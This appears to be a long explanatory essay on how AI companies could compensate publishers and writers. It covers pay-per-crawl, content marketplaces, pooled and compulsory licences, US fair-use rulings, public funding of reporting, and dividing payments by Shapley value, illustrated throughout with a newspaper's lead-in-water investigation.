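The weakness is that the charge applies only when a crawler fetches a page. After fetching the lead investigation, the AI company can store a copy, known as a cache, and use it to answer the next parent's question without sending a new request to the newspaper's server. Suppose the company pays $0.001 for the page and uses its copy in 10,000 answers. If half of those parents would otherwise have visited the newspaper, it has lost $250 in advertising in exchange for that $0.001.

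The newspaper could charge $250 for the fetch, but it would have to guess how many answers will use the page. It could forbid storage or charge for every use of the copy, but only the AI company can count those uses, so the newspaper would again depend on the buyer's figures. Charging by the fetch also favours pages that change often, because a crawler has to return to a page of live football scores all afternoon but may need to fetch an investigation only once.

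At the minimum price, a million fetches bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its share. The newspaper would need 15 million fetches to cover the $15,000 that the lead investigation cost. It can ask for more, but the broker Exa also charges $0.001 a page, and an AI company that can get the article or a close substitute from a broker has little reason to pay the newspaper more.

### Marketplaces

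If 1,000 publishers each negotiated a contract with each of 20 AI companies, they would need 20,000 contracts. A marketplace where everyone signs up once would need 1,020. Microsoft gives this as a reason for its Publisher Content Marketplace, which the company's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes as a pilot. Publishers set the terms on which AI companies may use their material for grounding, and AI companies choose what to license. Publishers then receive payment based on use and reports on that use.

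Microsoft designed the marketplace with large American publishers, including The Associated Press, Condé Nast and USA Today Co., and says that it will be open to publishers of all sizes. In February 2026 it was adding Yahoo as a buyer. Microsoft gave no prices but said publishers will be paid on "delivered value". Someone still has to measure that value, and Microsoft, which operates the marketplace, also runs an AI assistant, Copilot, that uses the content.

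Brookings criticizes this double role, describing a "double bind" in which publishers lose readers to AI products and then have to seek licensing income through systems that the same companies control. It argues that Google and Microsoft, its main examples, can gain power over publishers without exclusive contracts, because the operator of a marketplace sets its technical standards and sees data from both buyers and sellers. Start-ups offer only limited protection, since most depend on venture capital and a large technology company could buy them. Brookings compares this with online advertising, where independent companies once competed and Google ended up with an illegal monopoly.

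No intermediary seems to have answered Brookings directly. Microsoft had made the case for its marketplace four months earlier, when it said that joining is voluntary, that publishers keep ownership and set the terms, and that usage reports show them how buyers value their work. Brookings concedes that intermediaries give publishers better data and more control than secret one-to-one contracts do.

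The right to set terms protects publishers while they have other ways to sell. It would protect them much less if one marketplace came to handle most sales, because a publisher that disliked its fees or its ranking of sources would have nowhere else to go. The criticism also applies to some intermediaries more than others. Cloudflare doesn't run a rival to ChatGPT or Google search, so it isn't selling publishers a remedy for a loss of readers that it caused. But it does handle traffic for a very large number of sites and keeps its cut secret. Publishers could at least compare intermediaries if each one published its fees and let sellers take their usage records elsewhere.

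### Who is left out

Brookings finds that local newspapers, regional broadcasters, indigenous and ethnic media, and publishers in languages other than English are almost absent from the licensing market. Kelly thinks middle-sized publishers are in the worst position. Big publishers have lawyers, he says, and small ones mostly want people to discover them, while middle-sized ones have neither advantage. The two accounts are consistent if many small publishers are absent partly because they would accept readers instead of money. But an AI answer may bring neither readers nor money to a local newspaper that depends on advertising.

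Bargaining costs explain part of this. If a contract takes $20,000 of lawyers' time on each side, neither side will negotiate over an archive worth $10,000 a year. Pay per crawl and marketplaces reduce that cost, so they could bring in sellers that direct contracts exclude.

Letting owners set their own price can't create demand, however. The parents who benefit from the investigation into lead don't bargain with the newspaper. The AI company does, and it will offer only what the article adds to its own income. A right to refuse helps the newspaper least where its reporting has few readers and no other outlet would do the work.

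### What reaches the writer

The right to refuse belongs to whoever controls the rights to the text. A newspaper usually controls the work of its salaried reporters, and a journal publisher may control the work of a researcher who has signed over the copyright. A novelist who has kept the right to license AI uses can refuse a deal or ask for a share. Licensing money is therefore negotiated twice, once with the AI company and once with the writer.

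The public record suggests that little of the money from licensing reaches writers. Of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues studied, including 15 for academic material, only six mention sharing revenue with the people who made the content. Only one of those six has a public figure, $2,500, while the deals without revenue sharing whose values are public total $677.3 million. Writers may have received more than these figures suggest, because most contracts are secret and some publishers may pay royalties under older agreements with their authors. Reddit could keep all of its licence income because its volunteers had accepted terms of service that let the company reuse their posts.

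Salaried reporters could still benefit if licensing income paid for more reporting. News Corp's $50 million a year from OpenAI would cover more than 3,300 investigations like the one into lead, if the company chose to commission them.

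## The case for pooled and compulsory licences

A small newspaper and a large AI company may never negotiate, because the lawyers would cost more than the licence is worth. Supporters of pooled licences say the newspaper should join thousands of other copyright owners and let the AI company license all their work in one agreement. John Boyden of RSL, a non-profit that has built such a pool, argues in WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026) that one agreement could replace 100,000. He says most publishers' compensation is now "effectively zero".

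Pooling also makes it harder for an AI company to turn down a licence. The company can do without one newspaper if a blog has restated its findings, but it would struggle without any of the outlets in the county.

Some supporters prefer a compulsory licence, with a public authority setting the rate, because small owners then don't need bargaining power. Small owners make up most of the group outside any licensing scheme, which the Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* calls an "uncompensated majority".

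### The comparison with music

A radio station can't negotiate with every composer whose songs it plays, so it pays a society such as ASCAP for a blanket licence covering all the songs the society represents. The society works out which songs stations played, deducts its costs and divides the rest among its members. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) says that such organisations must distribute royalties fairly and transparently, often according to actual use as far as is economically possible. Doug Leeds, who co-founded RSL, compared it with ASCAP when speaking to Digiday.

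Supporters also draw on the history of online music. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026) traces it from Napster, the file-sharing service that preceded a collapse in music revenue, to the royalties that streaming services pay today. Peukert reviews studies that found new anti-piracy laws in France and Sweden raised sales only briefly, typically for less than six months. Listeners moved to legal services once these were cheap and convenient, and a single licence might make paying convenient for AI companies too.

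Music societies and streaming services must also choose how to divide the money, and that choice can matter as much as the size of the pool. Suppose two subscribers each pay $10 a month. One plays a star 90 times and the other plays a local band ten times. If the service pools the $20 and divides it in proportion to plays, the star gets $18 and the band gets $2. If it divides each subscriber's fee separately, the star and the band get $10 each. Peukert notes that economists disagree about which rule is fairer. For AI answers, the first rule would send most of the money to the sources that heavy users need, perhaps programming sites. Under the second, a parent who asks a few questions a month, one of them about lead, would send more money to the newspaper.

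The comparison is weaker for bargaining, because a station cannot replace a hit song as easily as a chatbot can replace a news report.

### The Internet Licensing Collective and Yahoo

RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) announced the pool and a technical standard, Really Simple Licensing, which lets a website state its terms in a form crawlers can read. AI companies did not comply with the standard at first, and Leeds told Digiday that enforcement was up to network companies, courts and governments.

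Schwartz (2026) reports in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* that the pool relaunched on 12 November 2026 as the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. Its first paying customer is Yahoo, which licenses content for an AI answer service called Scout. Yahoo was among the first companies to support the RSL standard in 2025, so its decision to sign up is weak evidence that a less sympathetic AI company would pay.

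Yahoo pays a blanket fee for everything in the pool. Leeds would not tell Guaglione (2026) the amount, but said in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that it depends on "demand-side revenue" and that the percentage rises as revenue grows. To illustrate with invented rates, a start-up might owe 5% of $10 million, or $500,000, while a large company might owe 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million. Leeds wants the fee to be low enough for new companies to enter the market.

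A blanket fee differs from the plan in RSL Collective's *Fair pay*, under which an AI company would owe a royalty each time a work helped to generate an output. With a blanket fee, Yahoo owes nothing extra if Scout reads three more pages before it answers. A charge per use would give Yahoo a reason to have Scout consult fewer sources.

ILC then has to divide the fee, which is harder than dividing money among songs. "A song is a song is a song, and content is very different," Leeds said, and a web page may hold a long investigation or one football score. ILC therefore began by defining its own unit of content, the "segment". The payment for each use depends on whether the AI system retrieved the text, used it for grounding or displayed it, and on whether the answer credited the publisher. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes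 an example in which using a publisher's text to check a fact might earn less than displaying detailed election results and crediting the Associated Press.

ILC does not appear to have published the weights, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose checking a fact earns one point, and displaying a segment with credit earns five. After costs, ILC has $900,000 to divide among 90 million points, so each point is worth one cent. Scout displays and credits the local blog's account of the lead tests in 2,000 answers, and checks the figures against the newspaper's article each time. The blog gets $100 and the newspaper gets $20. Google's pilot would pay the newspaper nothing, because it doesn't pay for confirming a fact. But even under ILC's rule, the newspaper, which paid the laboratory, earns a fifth as much as the blog that repeated the results.

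Leeds promises "clear, incentive-aligned allocation rules" in place of "another black-box payment experiment". Published rules would let members object to a weight that seems wrong. Members would still need Yahoo's records to know what Scout did with their pages, though Yahoo, like ProRata, saves no money by undercounting one publisher's share. The larger problem is that the fee is secret, so members cannot tell whether the pool is worth $1 million or $100 million. If Yahoo paid $10 million and ILC kept 10%, 3,000 members would receive an average of $3,000 each.

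### How much a pool might raise

On the day ILC launched, the publishing analytics firm Mather Economics released an estimate of what collective licensing could earn publishers. According to Guaglione, Mather estimated that publishers could receive 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, and that within three years the market could be larger than American display advertising. Mather started from OpenAI's and Anthropic's current annual revenue and used an economic model that includes scaling laws, equations that predict how much an AI model improves as its training data grows. *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026), a Japanese report on the launch, calls this Mather's own analysis, but it isn't clear whether anyone commissioned it.

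The estimate is best read as an upper limit on what publishers might ask for. Mather can use a scaling law to estimate how much worse a model would be with less text, but has to assume how much less customers would pay for the worse model. Training text as a whole is also worth more than the part that a pool's members own, since models learn from public-domain books, government documents and other material outside the pool. Yahoo's licence pays for content in answers, which a scaling law for training data doesn't cover.

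In April 2026 RSL told publishers it saw a $100 billion opportunity. At Mather's rates, AI companies would need revenue of roughly $290 billion to $670 billion to pay that much. Existing pools are far smaller. Digiday reports that Britain's Publishers' Licensing Services pays publishers more than £50 million a year from all its collective licences. Its chief executive, Tom West, said it was too early to calculate what AI would add. Press Gazette's *New AI licensing scheme helps smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* describes the organisation's AI scheme, in which publishers can choose to place works in an online store where AI companies can license them for both training and retrieval. According to Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies*, sums like those collective licences now pay are unlikely to be transformational.

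### A payment set by law

Peukert's analysis for the European Parliament makes the economic case for a compulsory licence to train on published works. In his model, people value an AI system more when it can learn from a broad and fresh collection of text. The collection goes stale at a steady rate. If it loses 10% of its informational value each year, then new works equal to 10% of the collection will keep the system as useful as before. If people write less than that, the system's value is multiplied by

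(new works produced ÷ new works needed)^m

where m measures how much freshness matters. With 80% of the needed works and m equal to 0.5, the system loses about 11% of its value.

The royalty has to pay for the missing works:

money for creators = AI companies' sales × royalty rate × (1 − share spent on administration)

A 5% royalty on $1 billion of AI sales would raise $50 million, or $45 million after administrative costs of 10%. Peukert compares that sum with the cost of getting people to produce the new work that is needed beyond what they would produce without payment. The best rate is the lowest one that covers this cost. A higher rate would mainly raise the price of AI for its users, who bear most of the cost of royalties in the model.

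Peukert compares this licence with three other rules, using estimates of the size of the AI market and the cost of new works. In the table, total benefit is what users, AI companies and creators gain, minus the costs of administration and of creating extra works.

| Rule | Can owners refuse? | Do AI companies pay? | Total benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence | No | Yes, at a set rate | $98.8 billion |
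| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | Yes | Yes, at a negotiated rate | $84.6 billion |
| Free use | No | No | $79.8 billion |
| Free use unless the owner opts out | Yes | No | $73.9 billion |

Peukert warns that these figures illustrate the model and are not policy advice. The "modest" royalty he favours is roughly half of AI companies' revenue, with creators receiving about $2.2 billion and the companies keeping about $2.3 billion. It looks small in the model only because users value AI at many times what they pay for it. If AI revenue were ten times larger and new works cost the same, a rate of about 5% would be enough. An authority setting the rate would need good, regularly revised figures for AI revenue and the cost of writing.

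Creators might not welcome the compulsory licence either. It covers the cost of their extra work but leaves them only $3 million better off, compared with $32.2 billion in the negotiated market. Peukert sees this as the purpose of the scheme, because paying creators more would raise prices without improving the supply of new work. A writers' union could fairly reply that users and AI companies get nearly all the benefit.

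Farchy and Blain (2025), in *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, a report to France's advisory council on copyright (CSPLA), argue that compulsory payments respond too slowly to market changes. They prefer a voluntary marketplace, which would need no new law and which existing collecting societies could help run. Copyright owners would propose annual licences at three levels: a basic rate for general-purpose models, a higher rate for specialised cultural and media models, and the highest rate for specialised models whose output competes with the works they use. Under this scale, the company behind the parent's chatbot would pay the basic rate, even though the chatbot's answer competes directly with the newspaper's article.

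Farchy and Blain would base payments on the revenue from deployed products, including products that businesses build on another company's model. They reject charging different prices for training, fine-tuning and retrieval, because a company could buy text cheaply for training and then use it for something more valuable. ILC's weights avoid this problem because they affect how publishers divide the fee, not how much Yahoo pays.

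In a December 2025 working paper, a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Copyright owners could not withhold their work, and one central body would collect the royalties. A bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would require payment for protected works used in training, but would let owners forbid that use.

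### Unequal works and the right to refuse

Critics object that a pool treats very different works alike. ILC's weights adjust for how an AI system used a text, but not for what the text cost to produce. The $15,000 lead investigation and a press release rewritten for $50 earn the same if Scout displays and credits both equally often. Pool members could vote to give original reporting a higher weight, but somebody would then have to decide which reporting is original.

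Owners of the most valuable archives may also do better alone. ILC lets members keep their separate deals and choose which licences to accept, so a large publisher can join without giving up much. But if large publishers sell directly to an AI company, the pool has less to offer that company, and small members lose some of the bargaining power they joined to get. A compulsory licence prevents this by including every owner, but it takes away their right to refuse.

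Peukert defends removing the right to refuse on the ground that refusals make AI worse for everybody. A few large owners, such as stock-photography sites, account for most use of existing opt-outs, so the works that remain are not a representative sample. This is a reasonable argument about the quality of AI systems, but it does not address the objections of a novelist who opposes AI training on principle, or of a newspaper that thinks the official rate is too low and can no longer refuse it. Voluntary pools let both of them refuse, but depend on AI companies choosing to pay. The Open Markets Institute says the rate at which AI bots bypass voluntary restrictions rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months.

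### Overhead, old catalogues and authors

Under a compulsory licence, the AI company doesn't have to search for owners, but whoever distributes the money still has to find them. Peukert cites research in which about 13% of European books still in copyright, and up to 95% of early twentieth-century newspapers, were orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or locate. Clearing rights could cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising the works. In his simulation, administration costs $243 million, about a tenth of the royalties, and 久遠 reports that ILC also promises to keep running costs to 10% or less. Peukert accepts that if costs were much higher, the best royalty could fall to nearly zero.

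Automation would help with pooled licensing. By 2021 YouTube's Content ID, which matches uploaded videos against a library of protected works, had processed hundreds of millions of claims, and in more than 90% of them the owner chose to earn money from the video instead of blocking it. But Content ID detects copied sound and pictures. Software used to pay writers for AI answers would have to recognise a reworded fact and work out where the AI system found it.

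Another objection is that a pool divided by use would pay for old and new work alike. An investor could buy the archive of a closed newspaper and collect royalties for years without employing a reporter. Peukert shares the concern, noting that when Britain in 1814 and the United States in 1998 lengthened copyright on existing works, prices rose but creation hardly increased. In his model the pool buys new works, but a real pool would need a rule to ensure this, such as a higher rate for recent articles. Supporters can reply that publishers often use income from old work to fund new work, though this would not apply to an investor who employs no reporters.

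Farchy and Blain suggest exploring a tax on AI companies' turnover or a support fund for human creation. Either could pay for an investigation before anyone writes it, but a committee would then choose which newspapers to fund. According to Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, a University of Amsterdam paper considers levies because licence fees may never reach authors. The paper also examines residual rights, which would let authors still claim payment after signing over their copyright.

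## The case against a general duty to pay

Revenue shares, marketplaces and compulsory licences are all based on the idea that an AI company owes something for using a published text. AI companies and some copyright scholars deny this. They think anyone may learn from public writing, and that a company should pay only for access to material it couldn't otherwise get. Defenders of open knowledge also want published text to stay free to use, because they think charging for it would shut people out. They think society should instead pay directly for the work of finding things out.

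### Free to learn from, paid for on access

In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google calls training on public web pages a "transformative, non-expressive use" and compares it to an art student taking inspiration from a walk through a gallery. Roxanne Carter, who leads Google's policy work on copyright, explained this more fully to British lawmakers in January 2026 (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). She said that training looks for statistical relationships between words. A model that saw only "peanut butter" would learn that "butter" follows "peanut" but nothing about peanut allergies, so it needs a huge and varied collection of text. On this account, the lead investigation teaches a model a little about how words like "lead" and "tap" go together, and the model takes none of the reporter's sentences.

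When a chatbot tells the parent which schools failed the test, it takes only facts from the article, and nobody owns facts. In Feist (1991), the US Supreme Court let a publisher copy names and numbers from a telephone company's directory and held that hard work alone doesn't create a copyright. The newspaper's $15,000 therefore gives it no claim over the lead levels. The newspaper also benefits from this rule. Its reporter relied on toxicologists' papers, council records and perhaps a rival's earlier story, and owed their authors nothing for the facts. A duty to pay for restated facts would be hard to confine to chatbots.

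The copyright scholar Matthew Sag adds an argument about scale in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025), pointing out that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a newspaper's archive holds 100,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each, that is as much text as 150,000 such archives. A separate contract for each archive, at the $20,000 in lawyers' time assumed earlier, would have cost Meta $3 billion before it paid for any articles. This is a good argument against separate contracts, but a weaker one against pools, which exist to avoid such contracts.

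Carter told the committee that Google doesn't need a licence to train on the open web but will pay for access to archives, specialised datasets and material that owners have opted out of training. According to *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* (Stein and Zaidi, 2025), Google also pays for extended display rights and delivery through data feeds. Its pilot of payments for pages used in answers is voluntary. Other sites get links, which Google says still send them readers. Owners who dislike this exchange can use Google-Extended, a robots.txt setting that keeps their pages out of training for future Gemini models, and then try to sell access.

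OpenAI also prefers deals of its own choosing to a general rule. In 2024 its head of media partnerships, Varun Shetty, said that its search product would compensate publishers with "significant incremental traffic from new audiences" (Maher, 2024, *OpenAI exec rules out sharing revenue from SearchGPT with publishers, for now*). By June 2026 he didn't see traffic as the "core value" for publishers, and when asked whether OpenAI was considering sharing advertising revenue, he replied "Not at this point" (Tobitt, 2026, *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers*). He suggested that the visitors ChatGPT sends may stay longer and subscribe more often, and that publishers gain from using OpenAI's technology.

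ChatGPT's advertisements were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). If a tenth of that came from advertisements beside answers that used publishers' pages, and OpenAI shared half of that tenth, as ProRata does with its revenue, those publishers together would get $50 million a year, about what News Corp alone reportedly receives under its contract. A revenue share would spread the money among everyone whose pages ChatGPT used, whereas Shetty said OpenAI chose its partners by looking at countries where many people use ChatGPT.

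### Publishers' replies

Unlike an art student studying paintings in a gallery, an AI company's crawler copies the whole article. Copyright restricts copying, so the company still needs a legal exception. Models can also repeat their training material. Carter said she didn't think this risk remained in Google's models, but the Harry Potter extraction that Peukert describes shows that at least one language model had retained far more than statistical relationships.

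Publishers also object to how Google decides which answers may call for payment. Digiday's *Google has drawn its AI payment lines* reports that Google thinks an answer may call for payment if it includes a brand, link or credit, but not otherwise. Google could then avoid paying for the lead investigation by leaving out the newspaper's name. One executive told Digiday that a missing credit doesn't affect how much value Google took from the journalism. Copyright law doesn't support the distinction either, because an answer that copies the newspaper's sentences can infringe with or without a link.

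A right to opt out reverses the usual rule that anyone who wants to copy a work must ask first. It also depends on crawlers obeying the opt-out. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) cites a publishing executive who had seen AI companies ignore robots.txt and had counted more than 12 million scrapes of his site in three months. Lord Knight, a member of the Lords committee, pointed out that robots.txt applies to whole sites, while a freelancer's article may appear on several sites they don't control. He wanted an opt-out for each work. Carter answered that nothing on the web is labelled as copyright and that licences change too often for a register to keep up.

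Danielle Coffey, who heads the publishers' trade group News/Media Alliance, told Digiday that payment is "a question of legality, not preference". Google's payments in Europe lend this some support. According to Erickson, the company pays more than 5,500 European publications to display their articles in Search, including in AI features. Press publishers there have had a separate legal right over online use of their articles since 2019, so whether Google pays seems to depend partly on local law.

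### Where American law stands

In the United States, most of these disputes depend on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. The first factor favours transformative uses, which give the material a new purpose or character. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) finds that judges are moving towards agreement that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but are sharply divided on other issues. Three cases have produced the main rulings, and Contreras (2026) summarises two of them in a table.

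| Case | What the company did | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (June 2025) | Trained on books and kept a library of pirated copies | Training was fair use; keeping the pirated library was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta (June 2025) | Trained on books | Fair use, because the authors had too little evidence of harm |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (appeal, September 2026) | Trained a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries | Not fair use |

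The judges in the first two cases ruled two days apart and disagreed about whether training resembles learning. In Bartz, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce competing books. In Kadrey, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because no schoolchild can turn out competing works without limit. He thought training without permission would often be illegal. Meta still won, which Contreras attributes to "poor lawyering" on the authors' side.

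The Ross case produced the first appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use. Ross was a start-up that wanted to replace Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, whose questions were based on thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, editors' short summaries of points of law. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross, an aspiring direct competitor, had used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's.

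A newspaper could argue that a chatbot answering questions about lead competes with it in the same way. An AI company could reply that a chatbot has thousands of purposes and writes its own answers, while Ross's tool had one purpose and only returned passages from court opinions. The judges stressed that they were not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross has since asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

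Courts also disagree about whether a lost licence fee counts as harm. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count it. Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the trial judge in Ross considered the effect on a potential market for training data. In October 2026, Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents rights holders, urged the New York judge hearing the cases against OpenAI to recognise such a market. The argument for counting lost fees is partly circular, because a publisher loses a fee only if the law entitles it to one. But the argument gets stronger with every licensing contract, so OpenAI's voluntary deals help the publishers who are suing it.

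### What Anthropic paid $1.5 billion for

Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright payout in American history, according to The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh ‘Fair Use’*. The money, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books with registered copyrights, settled the claim that Anthropic had downloaded books from pirate libraries and kept them. Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful, so the sum is not a price for training data, though people often cite it as one.

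The settlement covers only past conduct, so it gives Anthropic no licence for future training and leaves authors free to sue over its models' output. It also ended the case before an appeals court could decide whether Alsup was right about training. The regional newspaper could not have made the same claim, because a crawler that fetches articles from its public website isn't taking them from a pirate library. Guy Gadney, who runs the British AI studio Charismatic.ai, told the Lords committee that one-off payments like these are "unacceptable" by the standards of ordinary licensing, which usually gives creators a continuing share.

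### Answers built from retrieved pages

None of the three rulings settles whether an AI company may fetch the newspaper's article and write the parent an answer from it. The learning argument is weaker in that case, because the system works from a copy of the article and may write something that people read instead of the original. The argument about facts still applies, so a court would have to compare the answer with the article and decide whether the answer took the newspaper's wording and arrangement or only the findings.

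In November 2025 a federal judge in New York let news publishers proceed with a claim that Cohere's AI summaries, some built from retrieved pages, copied their articles too closely, but decided only that the claim was plausible. CNN has also sued Perplexity, which replies that it isn't liable for automated responses to users' questions, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. AppleInsider's *Judge gives Google legal permission to steal content for AI summaries* (2026) covers an antitrust ruling that didn't decide whether Google's summaries infringe copyright, although the headline suggests Google has already won that argument.

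Britain may take a different course from the United States. Carter asked Parliament for an exception that would let companies train on published works. She said it would clarify what Google was paying for and so lead to more deals. The Lords committee opposed a broad exception in its March 2026 report, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026). By May the government had confirmed that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out, as WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) reports.

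### Paying for the work and leaving the text free

Even if courts approve every use of the lead investigation, the newspaper will still have spent $15,000 and earned $10,000. Defenders of open knowledge take that loss seriously but don't want to recover it by charging for the text. EFF, an American digital-rights group, argues that restrictive rights holders should not endanger learning "by anyone", which includes libraries and volunteers as well as Google. Suppose a parents' group wants to build a free tool that answers questions about school safety from a million local news pages. The group would owe $1,000 at $0.001 a page and $250,000 at $0.25 a page. Google could afford either price. A fee high enough to support newspapers could therefore leave the largest AI companies with fewer rivals.

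Efforts to protect paid access can also close off text that people used to read and preserve freely. In August 2025 Reddit began blocking the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, from saving most of Reddit's pages because AI companies had been copying Reddit posts from the archive. The block protects Reddit's licence income, but future historians will have fewer posts to read.

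Since 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation has sold companies fast, reliable feeds of Wikipedia's articles and edits, with technical support, through its Wikimedia Enterprise service. Anyone may still copy the same articles for free. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 the foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers. These companies are paying for delivery, which fits Google's view that access to content is worth paying for but learning from it is not.

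The service can pay for servers and staff, but most of the foundation's money still comes from donations. A newspaper can't easily copy this model, because reporting is its largest cost and an AI company can get the newspaper's investigations without a fast feed.

Direct funding would pay for the reporting itself. If 20,000 households in the town would each give $2 to know about the lead, the investigation is worth $40,000 to them, far more than it costs. But the newspaper has no practical way to collect that money. With a $15,000 grant, it could investigate anyway, and every parent, rival paper and chatbot could use the findings freely. Gadney told the Lords committee that relying on income from old work "implies the content already has to exist", and asked who would fund its creation.

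The money could come from general taxation, a household fee like the one that funds the BBC, or a levy on AI companies. Several European countries already put a levy on devices used for copying and share the proceeds among rights holders. A 1% levy on ChatGPT's advertising revenue, at its August rate, would raise $10 million a year, enough for more than 660 investigations like the one into lead. Nobody would have to trace an answer to its sources or wait for a court to rule on fair use.

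Publishers have good reasons to be wary of depending on public money. Governments can withdraw it. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had promised to public broadcasting, and the corporation that distributed the money soon began to shut down. A newspaper that reveals lead in public schools may also embarrass the officials who fund it. Long-term budgets and independent grant committees reduce this danger, though a committee could still prefer safe subjects. Publishers can also object that grants from general taxation would make the public pay for reporting that AI companies use for profit. A levy on AI companies would meet that objection, but it would also be compulsory, and the companies would probably resist it as firmly as a licence fee.

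## Dividing credit by Shapley value

Revenue shares and licensing pools, unlike a levy, need a rule for dividing a payment among several pages that support the same answer. The best-known rule is the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, published it in 1953 and later won a Nobel prize partly for it. Parallel says it uses Shapley values to pay the sources in its Index, and American judges have used them to set music royalties.

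### The formula and its axioms

In game theory, a cooperative game is any situation in which a group produces something together. The game has a list of players and a value function, v, which gives a number to every possible set of players. For an AI answer, the players might be the pages the system retrieved, and v(S) might be how good the answer would be if the model had seen only the pages in set S.

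Suppose the parent's chatbot retrieves two pages about lead in the school's water, and its answer makes a single point. Page A, the newspaper's investigation, scores 0.9 out of 1 for how well it supports that point. Page B, the local blog's account of the same tests, scores 0.6. A set of pages is worth the highest score among its pages, since one good page is enough to support the point. A alone is worth 0.9, B alone 0.6, and the two together 0.9.

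A page's Shapley value is the value it adds when the pages arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If A comes first, it adds 0.9 and B adds nothing. If B comes first, it adds 0.6 and A adds the remaining 0.3. The averages are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. If the AI company has nine cents to share for this answer, the newspaper gets six and the blog gets three.

With m players, the general formula for player i is

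φ(i) = sum over every set S without i of [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! ÷ m! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the set. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions (axioms). The first, efficiency, requires the shares to add up to the value of the whole group, as 0.6 and 0.3 add up to 0.9. Paying each page the value the answer would lose without it (its leave-one-out value) breaks this condition. Removing A lowers the value by 0.3 and removing B doesn't change it, so two-thirds of the value would go to nobody.

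Under the symmetry axiom, two players who add the same amount to every set get the same share. Under the null-player axiom, a player who never adds anything gets nothing. Additivity applies to games that break into parts. For example, if an answer makes two separate points, a page's share for the answer is the sum of its shares for the two points.

These reasonable-sounding conditions let a publisher gain credit by duplicating its own page. Suppose the newspaper posts a copy of its article at a second address, and the chatbot retrieves all three pages. All three support the point up to a score of 0.6, so they get 0.2 each for that part. Only the newspaper's two pages support the part from 0.6 to 0.9, so each of them gets another 0.15. The newspaper's pages therefore get 0.35 each, and the blog gets 0.2. The newspaper's total has risen from 0.6 to 0.7 at the blog's expense, although the answer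 is no better. If the newspaper had nine identical pages in total, the blog would get 0.06.

The problem arises because each page counts as a player, and the copies don't violate any of the axioms. If the AI company counted each owner as one player instead, the newspaper would get 0.6 again. But the company would need to know who owns every page, and counting owners would not stop a stranger from reposting the article on an unrelated site and collecting 0.35, mostly at the newspaper's expense.

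### The number of sets

An exact calculation needs the value of every possible set of pages. Each page is either in a set or out of it, so m pages make 2^m sets: 64 for six pages, 1,024 for ten, and more than a billion for 30.

The Shapley value is easy to calculate for two pages with known scores. In a working system, though, finding v(S) usually means having a model write a new answer from the pages in S and having a model grade it. Suppose this costs a tenth of a cent per set. Six pages form 64 sets, which would cost 6.4 cents, more than the five cents of revenue assumed earlier for a subscriber's question. Thirty pages form over a billion sets, which would cost more than $1 million.

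Programmers can estimate Shapley values by drawing random orders of the pages and averaging what each page adds. Another common method, KernelSHAP, fits a simple linear model to a sample of sets of pages. When there are many pages, both methods cost far less than an exact calculation, but the company still pays for an answer and a grade for every set sampled.

### Royalties for training data

Training makes the problem worse, because finding the value of each set would require training a model on it. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed Data Shapley in 2019 to measure how much each piece of training data adds to a model's performance. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to calculate royalties for each output.

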